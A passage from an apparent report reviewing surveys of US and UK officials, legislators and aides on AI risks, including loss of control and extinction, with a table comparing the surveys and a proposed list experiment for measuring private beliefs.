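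The practitioners were less worried about the most extreme outcomes. Only 26% put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of them evidently think that AI could operate outside human control without killing millions. Some may have been thinking of passive loss of control, since 39% ranked people gradually ceding agency to AI among the top three threats. An official with these views would be sincere in warning about loss of control but exaggerating in calling extinction a serious possibility.

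Their answers also show why inaction is poor evidence that officials don't believe the scenarios. Of the 56 people who both estimated the risk of catastrophe and named the highest risk society should accept, 61% gave an estimate at or above their own limit. Yet respondents also complained that the government had no procedure for acting on a warning sign.

The results do not represent American officials in general. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the work. Of the respondents, 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or higher, but that share would drop to about 28% if everyone who was invited but did not take part had put the chance below 10%. Only about 16 respondents had worked in Congress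 or for an agency that serves it.

Surveys of elected politicians have mostly not asked whether they believe AI scenarios. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey of state legislators, 73% chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over one that stressed its benefits for innovation. In the same survey, 96% supported the careful management of AI, but that is so easy to agree with that the answers show little about what legislators believe. Aides may also answer surveys on a politician's behalf.

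*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that 56% of local officials expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Republicans and Democrats expected similar effects, but Democrats wanted more regulation. Votes on AI rules are therefore a poor guide to what officials think AI will do. Hatz and colleagues report on harms including surveillance, misinformation and job losses, but not on extinction or loss of control.

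In Britain, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% of MPs were optimistic about AI and that only 23% felt they understood its implications. In *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the communications consultancy Teneo, 29% of MPs chose unpredictable and perhaps irreversible harm as the argument against AI that would be most persuasive "to MPs", while 31% chose fraud and abuse and 17% chose the loss of middle-income jobs. MPs who dismiss the risk of irreversible harm could still choose that argument if they believed it would persuade their colleagues. The answers would help a speaker choose a convenient argument, but they do not show how many MPs fear such harm themselves.

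Polls have asked state legislators and congressional aides about their use of AI and about its regulation. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most respondents to an anonymous poll said they used AI in their own work. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57% of aides in one poll wanted a combination of federal and state rules. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 11% of senior aides thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended. None of these answers shows whether the respondents fear superintelligence or have even thought about it.

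| Survey | Who answered | When | Coverage | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues | 129 state legislative offices | From December 2021 | About 2% of the 7,355 legislators emailed | Risks and regulation |
| Hatz and colleagues | 524 and then 504 elected local officials | 2022 and 2023 | Random samples | Effects of AI and possible policies |
| Appraise | 108 MPs | May 2023 | 17% of the House of Commons | Optimism and understanding |
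| Teneo | 102 MPs | Early 2026 | 16% of the House of Commons | Which arguments would persuade MPs |
| Axios | 40 Ohio legislators | March 2026 | 30% of the legislature | Use of AI and policy |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 national-security practitioners | April to July 2026 | 32% of the 350 people invited | Risks, timelines and military use |

Interviews are even scarcer. The fullest first-hand account of private conversations with legislators comes from Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI. She was trying to win their support, so they may have been polite to her or sounded more worried than they were.

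Researchers could get closer to private beliefs with a list experiment, a standard method for sensitive questions. They would give half the legislators four unrelated statements and the other half the same four plus "AI could escape human control within my lifetime". Each legislator would report only how many statements he or she agrees with. If the averages were 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% would believe the extra statement, and nobody would know which legislators they were. However, the method needs many people. If the totals typically varied by about one statement, a survey of 100 MPs would have a margin of error of nearly 40 percentage points either way. Even with all 535 members of Congress, the margin would be about 17 points.
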